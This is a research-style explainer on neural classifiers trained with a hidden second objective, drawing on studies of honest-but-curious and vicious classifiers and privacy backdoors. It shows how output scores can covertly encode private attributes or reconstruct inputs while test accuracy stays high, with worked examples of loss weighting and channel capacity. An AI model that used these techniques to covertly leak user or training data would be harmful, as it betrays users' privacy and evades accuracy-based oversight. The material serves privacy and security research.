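# Hidden second objectives in neural networks: how a model can leak private data while keeping its claimed accuracy

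## What is a hidden second objective, and who could give a model one?

A hidden second objective is a goal that someone builds into the training of a neural network without telling the people who use the network or supply its data. Take a photography app that detects smiles. The detector runs on the phone, the photograph stays there, and the app sends the company one number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the person is smiling. The company can get a good estimate and also use the number to infer something about the face unrelated to smiling. Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021), in *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, built a smile detector of this kind and could infer from its output whether the person in the photograph was white.

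### Classifiers, losses and scores

The smile detector is a classifier, a model that picks its answer from a fixed list of categories, called classes. Its classes are "smiling" and "not smiling". Like most current image classifiers, it is a neural network, a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers called weights. The classifiers in the 2021 experiments had about 250,000 weights, which is small.

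A training program sets the network's weights. It runs the network on examples whose right answers are known and computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get further from the right ones. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes training as a cycle of two passes. The forward pass produces predictions and their loss, and the backward pass adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. After enough cycles, the loss stops falling. The developer then tries the network on a test set, which is a set of examples kept out of training, and reports its accuracy, the fraction of answers that are correct. Running the finished network on a new input, such as a user's photograph, is called inference.

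The loss therefore defines what the network learns to do, and it can have more than one part. Even in ordinary practice, it is usually the average error over the training examples plus a penalty that discourages needlessly complicated models. Whoever writes the loss decides what goes into it. The user gets only the weights and the recipe for calculating with them, not the loss, and even someone who inspects every weight will find no statement of what training minimised. In *Vicious Classifiers*, Malekzadeh and Gündüz describe a user in this position, who knows the task the provider claims for the model but not the exact training objective. In this report, the claimed task is the task that the provider names.

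One more detail matters for everything that follows, namely the form of the answer. A classifier does not start by picking a class. It first computes one raw score for each class, also called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A standard formula called softmax then turns the raw scores r₁, r₂, … into soft scores, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

soft score of class i = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + …)

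Raw scores of 2 for "smiling" and 0 for "not smiling" become soft scores of about 0.88 and 0.12. Raw scores of 5 and 3 become the same soft scores, because the formula depends only on the difference between the raw scores. The rescaling therefore loses information, so a company that receives raw scores gets more information than one that receives soft scores. With two classes, one soft score is enough because the two add up to 1. Finally, a rule such as "smiling if the score is above 0.5" gives the predicted class.

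Companies have legitimate reasons to ask for scores and not just the predicted class, so a request for them isn't a sign of bad faith. Scores show how sure the model is, let a service list its best few guesses, and help detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. A customer can also combine scores from several services to make a better decision.

### When the provider trains the model and receives its answers

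In the smile-detector case, the user's input is the private data at risk. The provider trains the classifier and chooses both the training data and the loss. The user, who need not appear in the training data, runs the finished classifier once on her photograph and releases the scores. The provider then feeds those scores to a decoder, a second model that it trained earlier and kept secret, to recover the hidden information.

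Two kinds of protection are common. With on-device computation, the classifier runs on the user's phone, and the user can often inspect its weights (a white-box view). With encrypted computation, the provider's servers process data they cannot decrypt, and the user sees only the answers, not the weights (a black-box view). Both techniques hide the photograph and all the network's intermediate results from the provider. The provider still receives the scores, because it needs them to deliver the service. Malekzadeh and Gündüz give the example of age checks, where a shop or website must learn the outcome before it lets the customer open an account or pay.

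Malekzadeh and colleagues discuss an insurer that drew criticism when it announced that its software used "non-verbal cues" in claimants' videos to identify fraud. They argue that processing the video on the claimant's own device and releasing only a probability of fraud would not be enough to protect the claimant's privacy, because a provider can design the model so that this number also reveals another attribute of the claimant. Experiments with such models have recovered anything from a single private attribute to an approximate copy of the whole input.

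The 2021 paper calls the provider in this setting semi-trusted. The provider supplies a working service and takes only the data the user agreed to release, but it tries to learn more from those data than the user expects. Cryptographers had long used the phrase "honest but curious" for a party to a joint computation that follows the rules but extracts what it can from the messages it legitimately receives. The paper applies the phrase to the classifier instead.

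### When a data holder trains with someone else's code or base model

Sometimes the provider supplies only the training code and never runs the service. A hospital with medical images, for example, may want its own classifier but have nobody on staff who can write training code, so it uses a ready-made library or buys a training program on an online marketplace. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, asked what a malicious author of such code could achieve. In this case, the data at risk are the training data.

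In this scenario, the data holder trains the model on its own machines or on a secured platform. The training code's author sees neither the data nor the training run, and the code cannot send messages out while it runs. After training, the data holder measures accuracy on a test set. If the accuracy is good enough, the data holder accepts the model and either publishes the weights or lets outsiders query it. The author can reach the model only after this release, by downloading it as a member of the public or querying it as a customer.

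A sealed training environment stops code from copying the data to an outside server. In 2017, the marketplace Algorithmia told users who worried about such leaks to choose programs without internet access. But the environment must still release the trained model, which can carry the data with it. On-device and encrypted computation have the same gap, because they must also release the output the product needs.

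Since then, the most common thing for developers to borrow has become the model itself. Few train a large model from scratch. Most download a base model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that a person who tampers with the weights of a base model can later reconstruct individual examples from the data used to fine-tune it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, studied the same risk in open language models. In their setting, the organisation that releases a model can only send ordinary queries to a product that another firm has built on it. With that access, they recovered much of the firm's private fine-tuning data.

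Someone outside the organisation whose name is on a tool can also add a hidden second objective. Song and colleagues point to attackers who break into a code repository and alter a library that thousands of people trust. Base models are vulnerable too. *Privacy Backdoors: Enhancing Membership Inference through Poisoning Pre-trained Models* (2024) warns about altered copies of well-known models uploaded under a familiar name to public hubs such as Hugging Face, where developers tend to assume that a model does its stated job and nothing more. A published checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, would expose an altered copy, but not a second objective that the original maker put there.

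### Overlearning, where nobody intended anything

Networks also learn things that no one intended them to. Song and Shmatikov (2019) named this overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. It is the phenomenon most similar to a hidden objective and the easiest to confuse with one.

Song and Shmatikov trained a small network to tell men from women in a collection of about 23,000 face photographs, which it did with 90.38% accuracy. Just before its final answer, such a network reduces the photograph to a list of numbers, called its internal representation. They trained a separate attack model to guess race from that list, and it was right 62.18% of the time, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the most common race. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in these photographs, so the network had not just used one as a stand-in for the other. When they trained the gender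 classifier on faces of only one race, the attack model still scored between 60.81% and 61.99% on a test set that included several races. In a second collection, with photographs of 500 people, an attack model could identify the person from a gender classifier's internal representation 33.65% of the time, compared with 1.42% for guessing.

Their explanation, which is partly conjecture, is that the simple visual features a network needs to tell gender may also reveal race or identity. If so, no set of features would work for gender without also revealing the other attributes. Attempts to remove the unwanted attribute are consistent with this. When a standard method was used to censor the representation during training, race inference accuracy fell to 53.28%, still well above guessing.

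The attacker in these experiments needed a good deal of access, though. He had to observe the internal representation of the victim's photograph, and to run the same part of the network on his own photographs, labelled by race, so that the attack model could learn to infer race from the representation. Attacks of this type still usually need such access. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes the best current ones as working from internal representations, and assumes an attacker with white-box access.

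If an app keeps the whole calculation on the phone, this attacker sees only the answer. Malekzadeh and colleagues tested how much an ordinary classifier's answer reveals. From the output of a normally trained gender classifier, a decoder could tell white from non-white faces no better than chance. Outputs reveal somewhat more when a classifier has more classes. When the decoder inferred race (in two groups) from an ordinary age classifier's output, it was right about 62% of the time with two age bands and 67% with five. They conclude that overlearning is not a major worry for users who release only outputs, and their figures support that for two-class models. A hidden objective changes the situation because it moves the information from inside the network, where on-device computation protects it, into the unprotected answer.

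### Memorisation and backdoors

Memorisation is the storage of particular training examples in a model's weights. It often happens by accident, as when large language models memorise a good part of their training text. *Survey: Leakage and Privacy at Inference Time* (Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) treats an example as memorised if the model assigns it a far higher probability than chance would explain. The familiar cause is overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training data than on new data. But the survey notes that memorisation can begin before overfitting does, so a model that passes the usual check for overfitting may still hold private records.

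Shmatikov and Song, in *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, trace both accidental and deliberate leaks to modern networks having far more capacity than their tasks use. When a network memorises data by accident, chance determines what it stores, and an outsider has to search for it. Someone who gives a model a hidden objective uses the spare capacity to store data they have chosen and know how to retrieve.

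A backdoor usually makes a model respond to a trigger with a wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. For example, a spam filter with a backdoor might let through any message that contains a certain odd phrase, but otherwise behave normally. The smile detector, by contrast, gives every photograph a sensible score that also carries the extra information, and it needs no trigger to do this.

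The boundary is less clear for training data. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that uses a trigger, and they call it a backdoor. But the attacker cannot have chosen the output in advance, because it is private text that the attacker has never seen and that entered the model only when another firm fine-tuned it. The attack also relies on the fine-tuned model having memorised that text in the ordinary way. This report counts such cases as hidden objectives because the base model's maker trained it for an undisclosed purpose, whatever the mechanism.

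### Honesty and curiosity

Malekzadeh and colleagues define two quantities for classifiers that leak an attribute of their input, and later sections use the same definitions. Let F be the classifier, G the provider's decoder, x an input from the test set, y the true answer to the claimed task, and s the true value of the private attribute.

The classifier has honesty δʸ if Pr[class decided from F(x) = y] ≥ δʸ.

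It has curiosity δˢ if Pr[attribute decided from G(F(x)) = s] ≥ δˢ.

Both probabilities are measured on the same test set. Honesty here means only test accuracy on the claimed task, so a classifier with an undisclosed objective can score as high on it as any other. Curiosity is the decoder's accuracy in predicting the private attribute from the classifier's outputs alone. The maker of an honest-but-curious classifier trains it to do well on both, while the maker of a standard classifier trains it only for honesty.

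A curiosity figure, like an accuracy figure, means little without a baseline. Google gives the example of a city where snow falls on 25 days in a century, so a model that predicts "no snow" every day is 99.93% accurate. Curiosity can also be high simply because the private attribute is correlated with the claimed task. In a collection of celebrity photographs that the 2021 paper used, about half the people have their mouths open, and a constant guess would be right about 51% of the time. From the raw output of a standard smile detector, which had not been trained to hide anything, a decoder got the mouth right 79.56% of the time. People who smile tend to open their mouths, and in the training photographs a person told only "smiling" or "not smiling" could already have guessed the mouth correctly in 77.5% of cases. The useful measure is therefore how far an honest-but-curious classifier's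 curiosity exceeds that of a standard classifier trained for the same claimed task.

The definition also ties curiosity to a particular decoder. An outsider testing a suspect classifier has to train their own decoder, and if it is worse than the provider's, they will underestimate the classifier's curiosity. The measure covers only one attribute, which the provider chose before training, so it does not fit what Malekzadeh and Gündüz call a vicious classifier, whose outputs let the provider rebuild an approximation of the entire input. They proposed a different measure for vicious classifiers, based on how close the rebuilt image is to the original and how unusual the original was.

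## How can one correct answer carry a second message?

If a smile detector counts any score above 0.5 as a smile, scores of 0.93 and 0.61 give the same answer. A provider can therefore move a score anywhere on the correct side of 0.5 without changing the answer or the measured accuracy, and can use the exact value to carry a second message.

Malekzadeh and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial data set in which every example has two yes-or-no attributes. One of them, y, is the claimed task and the other, s, is private. The two are independent, so knowing y is no help in guessing s. The classifier returns one score with four possible values:

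| Claimed task (y) | Private attribute (s) | Score | Answer at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | no |
| no | yes | 0.2 | no |
| yes | no | 0.8 | yes |
| yes | yes | 1 | yes |

A user who applies the threshold gets y right every time. Someone who knows the table and looks at the exact score gets both attributes right every time, so honesty and curiosity are both 100%. A classifier that returned only 0 or 1 would also have 100% honesty, but only 50% curiosity, the same as guessing.

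The user sees the same number as the provider, but people normally read a score as a degree of confidence. A score of 0.8 is unremarkable for a smile, so the user can't tell from it that the gap between 0.8 and 1 stands for another fact about the person.

The same freedom exists when a classifier returns a full set of soft scores. Take (0.95, 0.05) and (0.75, 0.25). The first class wins in both, but the second set is more evenly spread. Entropy puts a number on that spread. For soft scores p₁, p₂, … it is

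H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. For (0.95, 0.05) the two terms are about 0.07 and 0.22, which gives 0.29 bits. For (0.75, 0.25) they are about 0.31 and 0.50, which gives 0.81 bits. A completely confident answer has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. So two answers can agree on the class and still differ in a quantity that a decoder can compute.

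### Measuring the second message

Entropy applies to anything that varies from one input to the next, not just to a set of soft scores. If half the people in a collection of photographs are smiling, the attribute "smiling" has an entropy of 1 bit, which is how uncertain an observer is before seeing any particular photograph. Mutual information is the amount by which that uncertainty falls when the observer learns something else:

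I(a; b) = H(a) − H(a | b)

Here H(a | b) is the uncertainty about a that remains once b is known. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, point out that mutual information is symmetric, so b reveals as much about a as a does about b, and that, unlike ordinary correlation, it doesn't assume a particular form of relationship. It is zero only when the two quantities are independent.

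In the celebrity photographs that Malekzadeh and colleagues used, the mutual information between smiling and having an open mouth is 0.231 bits, so an observer who learns whether someone is smiling still has about 0.77 bits of uncertainty about the mouth instead of 1. The mutual information between smiling and wavy hair is only 0.003 bits. In the four-value example, if all four combinations are equally common, the score has 2 bits of entropy, one about y and one about s. The yes-or-no answer alone has 1 bit, none of it about s.

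Isolating the second message means subtracting whatever the answer already reveals. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does this for a different problem, in models that first score an input on a list of named concepts and then predict a label from those concepts. The paper defines leakage as the information about the label that the soft concept scores contain but their rounded versions do not. Replacing the label with the private attribute s gives I(s; score | answer), which is 1 bit in the four-value example.

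Soft scores can contain a lot of this extra information even when nobody put it there. In one experiment from *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), a "teacher" network learned the classes of random points on a plane. Each point's class was drawn at random from 20, so the teacher could only memorise them. A "student" network trained on the classes of 60% of the points got about 6% of the remaining points right, close to the 5% expected from guessing. A student trained on the teacher's soft scores for the same 60% got about 66% of the remaining points right, which means the scores for some points carried information about the classes of others.

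### The general problem

Malekzadeh and Gündüz state the provider's problem for the case in which the provider wants the whole input and not just one attribute:

maximise I(x; ŷ) subject to argmax(ŷ) = y

Here x is the input, y is the true class, ŷ is the list of scores that the classifier returns, and argmax(ŷ) is the class with the highest score. The condition on the right requires the top-scoring class to be the correct one, which is the claimed task. The quantity on the left measures how much the scores reveal about the input, and it doesn't include any private attribute. No classifier is right every time on real data, so Malekzadeh and Gündüz then replace the strict condition with a penalty for poor answers.

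The definition of mutual information gives

I(x; ŷ) = H(ŷ) − H(ŷ | x)

Most classifiers are deterministic, so the same photograph always produces the same scores. Knowing the input x leaves no uncertainty about the scores ŷ, so H(ŷ | x) is zero and the information that the scores carry about the input, I(x; ŷ), equals their entropy, H(ŷ). If a classifier added random noise to its scores, some of that entropy would be noise and would carry no message. Malekzadeh and Gündüz conclude that the provider can encode a second message in whatever entropy the claimed task leaves over, and that a vicious classifier should produce higher-entropy outputs than an honest one.

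This conclusion uses "entropy" in two senses. In the comparison of (0.95, 0.05) with (0.75, 0.25), it measures how uncertain a single answer is. In I(x; ŷ) = H(ŷ), it measures how much the scores vary across all possible inputs. Malekzadeh and colleagues write both as H(ŷ). A classifier that returned (0.75, 0.25) for every smile and (0.25, 0.75) for everything else would give high-entropy answers that carried no information beyond the claimed task. The mathematical argument covers only variation across inputs. Using entropy as a warning sign depends on whether individual answers also become less confident, which is a question for experiments.

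### A bottleneck with two exits

The formulation for a single private attribute grew out of an older idea. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to summarise a signal while keeping only the part that matters for some other purpose. A transcript of a speech, for instance, has far lower entropy than the sound recording but loses nothing about the words. They proposed to look for the summary t of a signal x that makes this quantity as small as possible:

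I(t; x) − β I(t; y)

The first term measures how much detail the summary keeps about the signal, and the second measures how much it keeps about the relevant quantity y. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0 the best summary is a single point, which carries no information, and as β grows the best summary becomes more detailed. Tishby and colleagues describe this as squeezing the information through a bottleneck.

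A classifier's output is a summary of its input, so the ideal output for the claimed task would carry the answer and nothing else. Malekzadeh and colleagues add a third term for the private attribute s and look for the classifier that minimises

βˣ I(ŷ; x) − βʸ I(ŷ; y) − βˢ I(ŷ; s)

where the three β values are weights. With βˢ = 0 this is the original bottleneck. With βˢ above zero, the output still discards most of the photograph, but it now keeps two things instead of one. If y and s are independent and evenly split, an output that determines both has to carry at least 2 bits about the input, whereas an output that determines only y can manage with 1.

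Malekzadeh and Gündüz's vicious classifier makes I(ŷ; x), the mutual information between its output and its input, as large as the claimed task allows, whereas the bottleneck method makes it small.

The same theory explains why a network's accuracy is such a poor guide to what else its output contains. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) considers networks that never make a mistake. The output of such a network carries exactly H(y) of information about the true class, which is the maximum possible. It must carry at least that much information about the input, but perfect accuracy sets no upper limit. Two error-free networks therefore perform equally well on the claimed task even if one returns only yes or no and the other encodes as much as it can about the input in its scores.

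### How much room there is

Any real output does have an upper limit, and it comes from counting. Strouse and Schwab give the chain of inequalities, which for a classifier reads

I(x; ŷ) ≤ H(ŷ) ≤ log₂(number of different outputs)

A bare label among Y classes can take only Y values, so it can carry at most log₂(Y) bits, which is 1 bit for a smile detector and about 10 bits for a classifier with 1,000 classes. Researchers who study leaks in ordinary software use the same rule. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves that a program can reveal no more about a secret input than the logarithm of its number of possible outputs. A program reaches this maximum when the input fully determines the output and every output is equally common.

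The limit is often far above the actual leak. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a password and replies "correct" or "incorrect". With two possible replies, the limit is 1 bit. But if the password is a random string of 64 bits, almost every guess is wrong, and one reply reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average.

If a classifier returns only the predicted class and is always right, its output is y, which leaves no room for a second message. The output reveals about s only what y reveals by correlation. To make it reveal more, a provider would have to make some labels wrong, which an accuracy test would detect. This is the main reason a label can carry much less hidden information than a score, but returning only labels doesn't fully protect private data. *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that many attacks that infer private attributes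 rely on confidence scores or other numerical outputs, but that some need only the label, and it constructs one such attack. These attacks usually assume that the attacker already knows everything about the person except the private attribute. In an early case, an attacker who knew a patient's other details could infer genetic markers from a model's recommended dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. A provider who receives many answers about the same person also collects up to log₂(Y) bits from each.

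When the classifier returns scores, the count depends on how many there are and how finely the computer stores them. A standard 32-bit number can take at most 2³² values, about 4.3 billion (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021, *Information Bottleneck*). The limit in bits for a list of scores is therefore the number of scores multiplied by the bits in each. Softmax lowers this limit by one score's worth of bits because softmax scores add up to 1. The table gives the resulting limits.

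| Output | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | 1 bit | 3.3 bits |
| Soft scores, 8 bits each | 8 bits | 72 bits |
| Raw scores, 8 bits each | 16 bits | 80 bits |
| Soft scores, 32 bits each | 32 bits | 288 bits |
| Raw scores, 32 bits each | 64 bits | 320 bits |

A correct answer uses little of this capacity. If a two-class score has 256 evenly spaced levels, half of them lie on each side of the threshold, so a correct answer uses 1 of the 8 bits and leaves 7. With ten raw scores, each class has the highest score in about a tenth of all possible combinations, so a correct answer uses about 3.3 of the 80 bits. Rounding reduces the capacity but doesn't eliminate it. A score rounded to one decimal place still has 11 possible values, or about 3.5 bits, and the four-value example would be unchanged.

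Softmax removes one number out of two for a smile detector but only one out of ten for a ten-class model, so the loss matters most when there are few classes. Consistent with this, Malekzadeh and colleagues found that private attributes were easier to read from raw scores than from soft ones, and that the difference shrank as the number of classes grew. Classifiers that answer several yes-or-no questions at once usually rescale each raw score separately with a function called a sigmoid. Malekzadeh and Gündüz point out that the sigmoid is one-to-one, so anyone who receives the rescaled score can convert it back into the raw one. The rescaling makes the scores look like probabilities, but the only information it removes is lost to rounding.

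The largest figure in the table is 320 bits, for ten raw scores. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size that Malekzadeh and Gündüz used, takes up 24,576 bits before compression. No decoder could recover every such image exactly from 320 bits, so a decoder has to fill in most of the picture from what it has learned about images of that kind.

### What a trained network achieves

Malekzadeh and colleagues observe that, in theory, a single real number can carry an infinite amount of information because its digits can go on forever. A function could, for example, give every possible photograph its own score, and anyone with the full list could use the score to look up the photograph. They add that the complexity of real data, the need for accurate answers and the constraints on the model rule out such a simple scheme.

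Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that many deterministic networks, if computed with unlimited precision, lose no information about their input at any layer. Different inputs always produce at least slightly different values, whatever the weights. I(x; ŷ) would then already be at its maximum (or infinite) for a perfectly honest smile detector, so the provider could not increase it by training.

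In practice, however, the decoder that looked for race in a normal gender classifier's outputs could not read whatever their last digits contained. Mutual information counts every difference between outputs, including differences that follow no learnable pattern, whereas curiosity counts only what a particular decoder gets right on new inputs. Curiosity is the more informative measure for a real classifier. The entropy argument is also weak at full precision, because honest and vicious classifiers alike may give nearly every photograph a different score.

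Lorenzen and colleagues measured what ordinary training does to this information. They trained small networks whose internal values had only 8 bits, so they could compute the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. One task used 4,096 artificial inputs with two classes, and another used handwritten digits. In all their experiments, the softmax output first gained information about the correct class and later lost information about the input. With 32-bit values, almost no information loss was visible between layers. So ordinary training tends to remove information about the input from the output, at least at coarse precision, by pushing inputs of the same class towards the same scores. But this is a by-product of a loss function that rewards only the right answer, and a provider who writes a different loss function has no reason to preserve it.

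A hidden objective has to work against that tendency, and it has other limits. By the data processing inequality, the output cannot reveal more about an attribute than the input does. If a photograph shows nothing about a person's blood type, no training will get the blood type into the score. The network must also infer the private attribute from the photograph, which may be hard, and encode it so that a decoder can still recover it for photographs that neither was trained on.

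The artificial example shows a mild version of the difficulty. It has four clean values only because the classifier rounds its two internal judgements, one for each attribute, to 0 or 1 before combining them. When Malekzadeh and colleagues left out the rounding, examples near a boundary received in-between scores, some of which fell in the wrong part of the range. Honesty dropped from 100% to 99% and curiosity from 100% to 95%. If an attribute is evenly split and errors are equally likely in both directions, guesses that are right 95% of the time convey about 0.71 bits. An 8-bit score has room for 7 bits beyond the correct answer, so even a leak this accurate uses only about a tenth of that space for one attribute.

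## How can training serve two objectives, and when does one cost the other?

A score has room for a second message, but training puts one there only if the loss rewards it. Whoever writes the loss can arrange this by adding a second term:

total loss = a × claimed-task loss + b × hidden loss

The claimed-task loss is small when the answers are right, and the hidden loss is small when the provider's decoder recovers what the provider wants. The multipliers a and b are fixed numbers, zero or larger, that set how much each loss counts. Only their ratio affects where the total is lowest, because doubling both doubles the total everywhere. A b of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of the training serves the hidden objective, since the two losses may be on very different scales.

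### What happens as b grows from zero

Setting b to zero gives ordinary training, while setting a to zero removes the claimed task from the training objective. When Malekzadeh and Gündüz set a to zero on image datasets with ten classes, accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing.

A toy model with a single adjustable number w shows what happens in between. Suppose the claimed-task loss is w² and the hidden loss is (w − 1)², so that w = 0 is best for the claimed task and w = 1 is best for the hidden objective. The total is lowest at w = b / (a + b). If a and b add up to 1, this gives:

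| b | Best w | Claimed-task loss | Hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Raising b from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the claimed-task loss and reduces the hidden loss by 0.19. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.16 to the claimed-task loss and reduces the hidden loss by 0.24. The first step adds so little to the claimed-task loss because a smooth loss is almost flat around its lowest point. The hidden loss still slopes there, so the same small step reduces it noticeably.

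If the toy model has a second adjustable number, v, and the hidden loss is (v − 1)² instead, then setting w = 0 and v = 1 brings both losses to zero for any positive a and b. Meeting the second goal no longer makes the model worse at the first.

A real rise in a classifier's loss on the claimed task need not reduce its accuracy on that task. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the right answer. If that score drops from 0.93 to 0.61, the loss rises from 0.07 to 0.49, but the classifier still picks the right answer.

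### The same formula in the open

Training one network for several tasks at once is called multi-task learning. According to *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023), a weighted sum of the tasks' losses has been the default way to do it since the field began. Usually the tasks share most of the network and each has its own output. Developers hope the network will learn better features from the pooled data of related tasks than it would from each task alone. Unlike with a hidden objective, everyone involved knows what the tasks are.

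Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used such a sum to teach Spanish to small language models that had learned mostly English. One term rewarded good predictions of Spanish text, and the other penalised changes in the model's predictions on text like its earlier training data. A model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. Another, trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, had little spare capacity and could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English. The multiplier set the trade-off between the two languages. These models are real counterparts of the two versions of the toy model.

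Three conditions reduce how much a second objective harms performance on the first: spare capacity, correlation between the two tasks, and features that are useful for both. Researchers have proved this for spare capacity and correlation in simple models. The evidence for shared features comes from experiments, and their results are mixed.

### The exchange rate for a linear classifier

Malekzadeh and colleagues work out a case in which none of these conditions holds. Their classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. When the inputs are points on a plane, its decision boundary is one straight line. The data are those of the four-value example, with independent attributes y and s, and for each attribute there is a straight line that separates its two classes perfectly. On these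 data,

honesty = 1.5 − curiosity

| Curiosity | Honesty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 (guessing) |

Such a rule can arise when classifying points spread evenly around a circle. Suppose a vertical line through the centre separates the classes of y, and a horizontal line separates those of s. A classifier that starts with the vertical line and turns it by t degrees gets y wrong in two wedges of t degrees each. Those wedges hold t/180 of the points, so honesty falls to 1 − t/180. Curiosity rises to 0.5 + t/180 because the line is now closer to the horizontal. The two always add up to 1.5, because turning the line towards one attribute turns it away from the other.

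The paper states the rule for any logistic regression on these data, but the rule is an upper limit on how well such a classifier can do. For example, a classifier with all its weights at zero gives every point the same score and is right only half the time on each attribute.

The four-value classifier scores 1 on both honesty and curiosity because it combines two logistic regressions, one for each attribute. Each regression has its own line, which doesn't have to turn to fit the other attribute. Malekzadeh and colleagues attribute the result to doubling the capacity, but the combined classifier is also nonlinear, so the number of weights isn't the only difference. Without rounding, honesty and curiosity still add up to 1.94, compared with 1.5 for the single line, so the rounding isn't essential.

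### Why training can stop short of the optimum

The same paper also analyses what a hidden term does during training when the losses are convex, meaning that each is shaped like a bowl with no separate dips. The decoder stays fixed. Let V be half the squared distance between the classifier's current weights and the weights that are best for the claimed task, and let μ be a lower limit on how sharply the claimed-task bowl curves. Malekzadeh and colleagues show that training changes V at a rate of at most

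−2aμV + b × (hidden loss at the claimed-task optimum − current hidden loss)

When b is zero, only the first part remains, and V shrinks exponentially towards zero. When b is above zero, the second part can push the weights away from the claimed-task optimum whenever their hidden loss is lower than the optimum's. The first part pulls the weights back less strongly as V shrinks, but the push from the second part does not necessarily weaken. The inequality therefore guarantees only that V ends up no larger than about bG / (2aμ), where G is the most by which the hidden loss can fall below its value at the claimed-task optimum.

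Training gets within some distance of the claimed-task optimum, and the proven bound on that distance grows with b. Exact convergence requires the same weights to be best for both losses, in which case G is zero. The proof applies only to convex losses, and it bounds the distance between weights, not the change in accuracy. A deep network's loss isn't convex. Many different settings of its weights can do equally well on the claimed task, and some of them may also serve the hidden objective.

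### Spare capacity

Hu and colleagues prove that capacity can remove the conflict in linear networks where k tasks share a layer of q units and each task has its own output. If q is at least k, every task can reach its own lowest possible loss at the same time, and any choice of positive multipliers achieves this. If q is smaller than k, lowering one task's loss eventually raises another's. They add that the result for wide networks extends to non-linear networks wide enough to fit all the tasks. However, the result concerns the loss on training examples, while honesty and curiosity are accuracies on new examples.

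A limit in bits comes from Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*. For two tasks it reads

I(z; y) + I(z; s) ≤ C + I(y; s)

Here z is the representation that the tasks share, and C is the most information it can carry about the input. Two independent, evenly split attributes again need at least 2 bits. Smiling and having an open mouth share 0.231 bits of information, so about 1.77 bits could be enough for that pair. If all the tasks are independent, the capacity needed grows in proportion to their number. The inequality proves that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when capacity is too small, but there may still be a loss when capacity is large, because training may not find the best use of it.

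In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest product of feature importance and task multiplier. The multiplier is how often the task comes up in training. For example, a claimed task might have three features of importance 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and a hidden objective one feature of importance 1. If the claimed task's multiplier is a = 0.9 and the hidden objective's is b = 0.1, the products are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.225 for the claimed task and 0.1 for the hidden objective, so a network with room for three features keeps only the claimed task's features. If a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, the hidden feature's product is 0.3, and it displaces the claimed task's weakest feature, whose product is 0.175. A network with room for four features keeps them all in both cases.

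Huang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. They mixed small amounts of invented tasks into ordinary training text, such as working out which of two arbitrary tokens comes first in a made-up order. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. In the 20-million-weight model, updates from ordinary text often conflicted with updates for the invented task, while in the billion-weight model the two were almost independent. A term with a small b is in a similar position to a rare task, though none of these experiments involved a hidden objective.

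For honest-but-curious classifiers, there is one direct test of capacity. Malekzadeh and colleagues took a classifier for three age bands that also revealed race in three groups through its raw scores, and made its layers narrower:

| Width of each layer | Honesty | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 81.17% | 83.14% |
| Half | 80.33% | 81.52% |
| One eighth | 70.80% | 69.75% |
| One sixteenth | 62.74% | 63.20% |

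Halving the width reduced honesty by less than one percentage point, so the full-size network had spare capacity. Further cuts reduced both figures together. This could be because the two objectives compete, or because the smaller networks are too small for either task. The test didn't include standard classifiers of the same sizes, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Ten face attributes in one network

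Malekzadeh and Gündüz made a comparison of the kind that is missing there, though for ordinary multi-task learning. They trained a network of about 7 million weights on ten attributes of celebrity faces, first separately for each attribute and then for all ten together. These are the test accuracies:

| Attribute | Alone | Jointly | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 97.47% | 97.45% | −0.02 |
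| WearingLipstick | 92.92% | 93.38% | +0.46 |
| Smiling | 92.22% | 92.00% | −0.22 |
| HeavyMakeup | 89.53% | 89.54% | +0.01 |
| BlackHair | 87.54% | 85.34% | −2.20 |
| HighCheekbones | 86.45% | 86.02% | −0.43 |
| BrownHair | 85.51% | 84.20% | −1.31 |
| Young | 85.43% | 85.40% | −0.03 |
| WavyHair | 80.41% | 79.45% | −0.96 |
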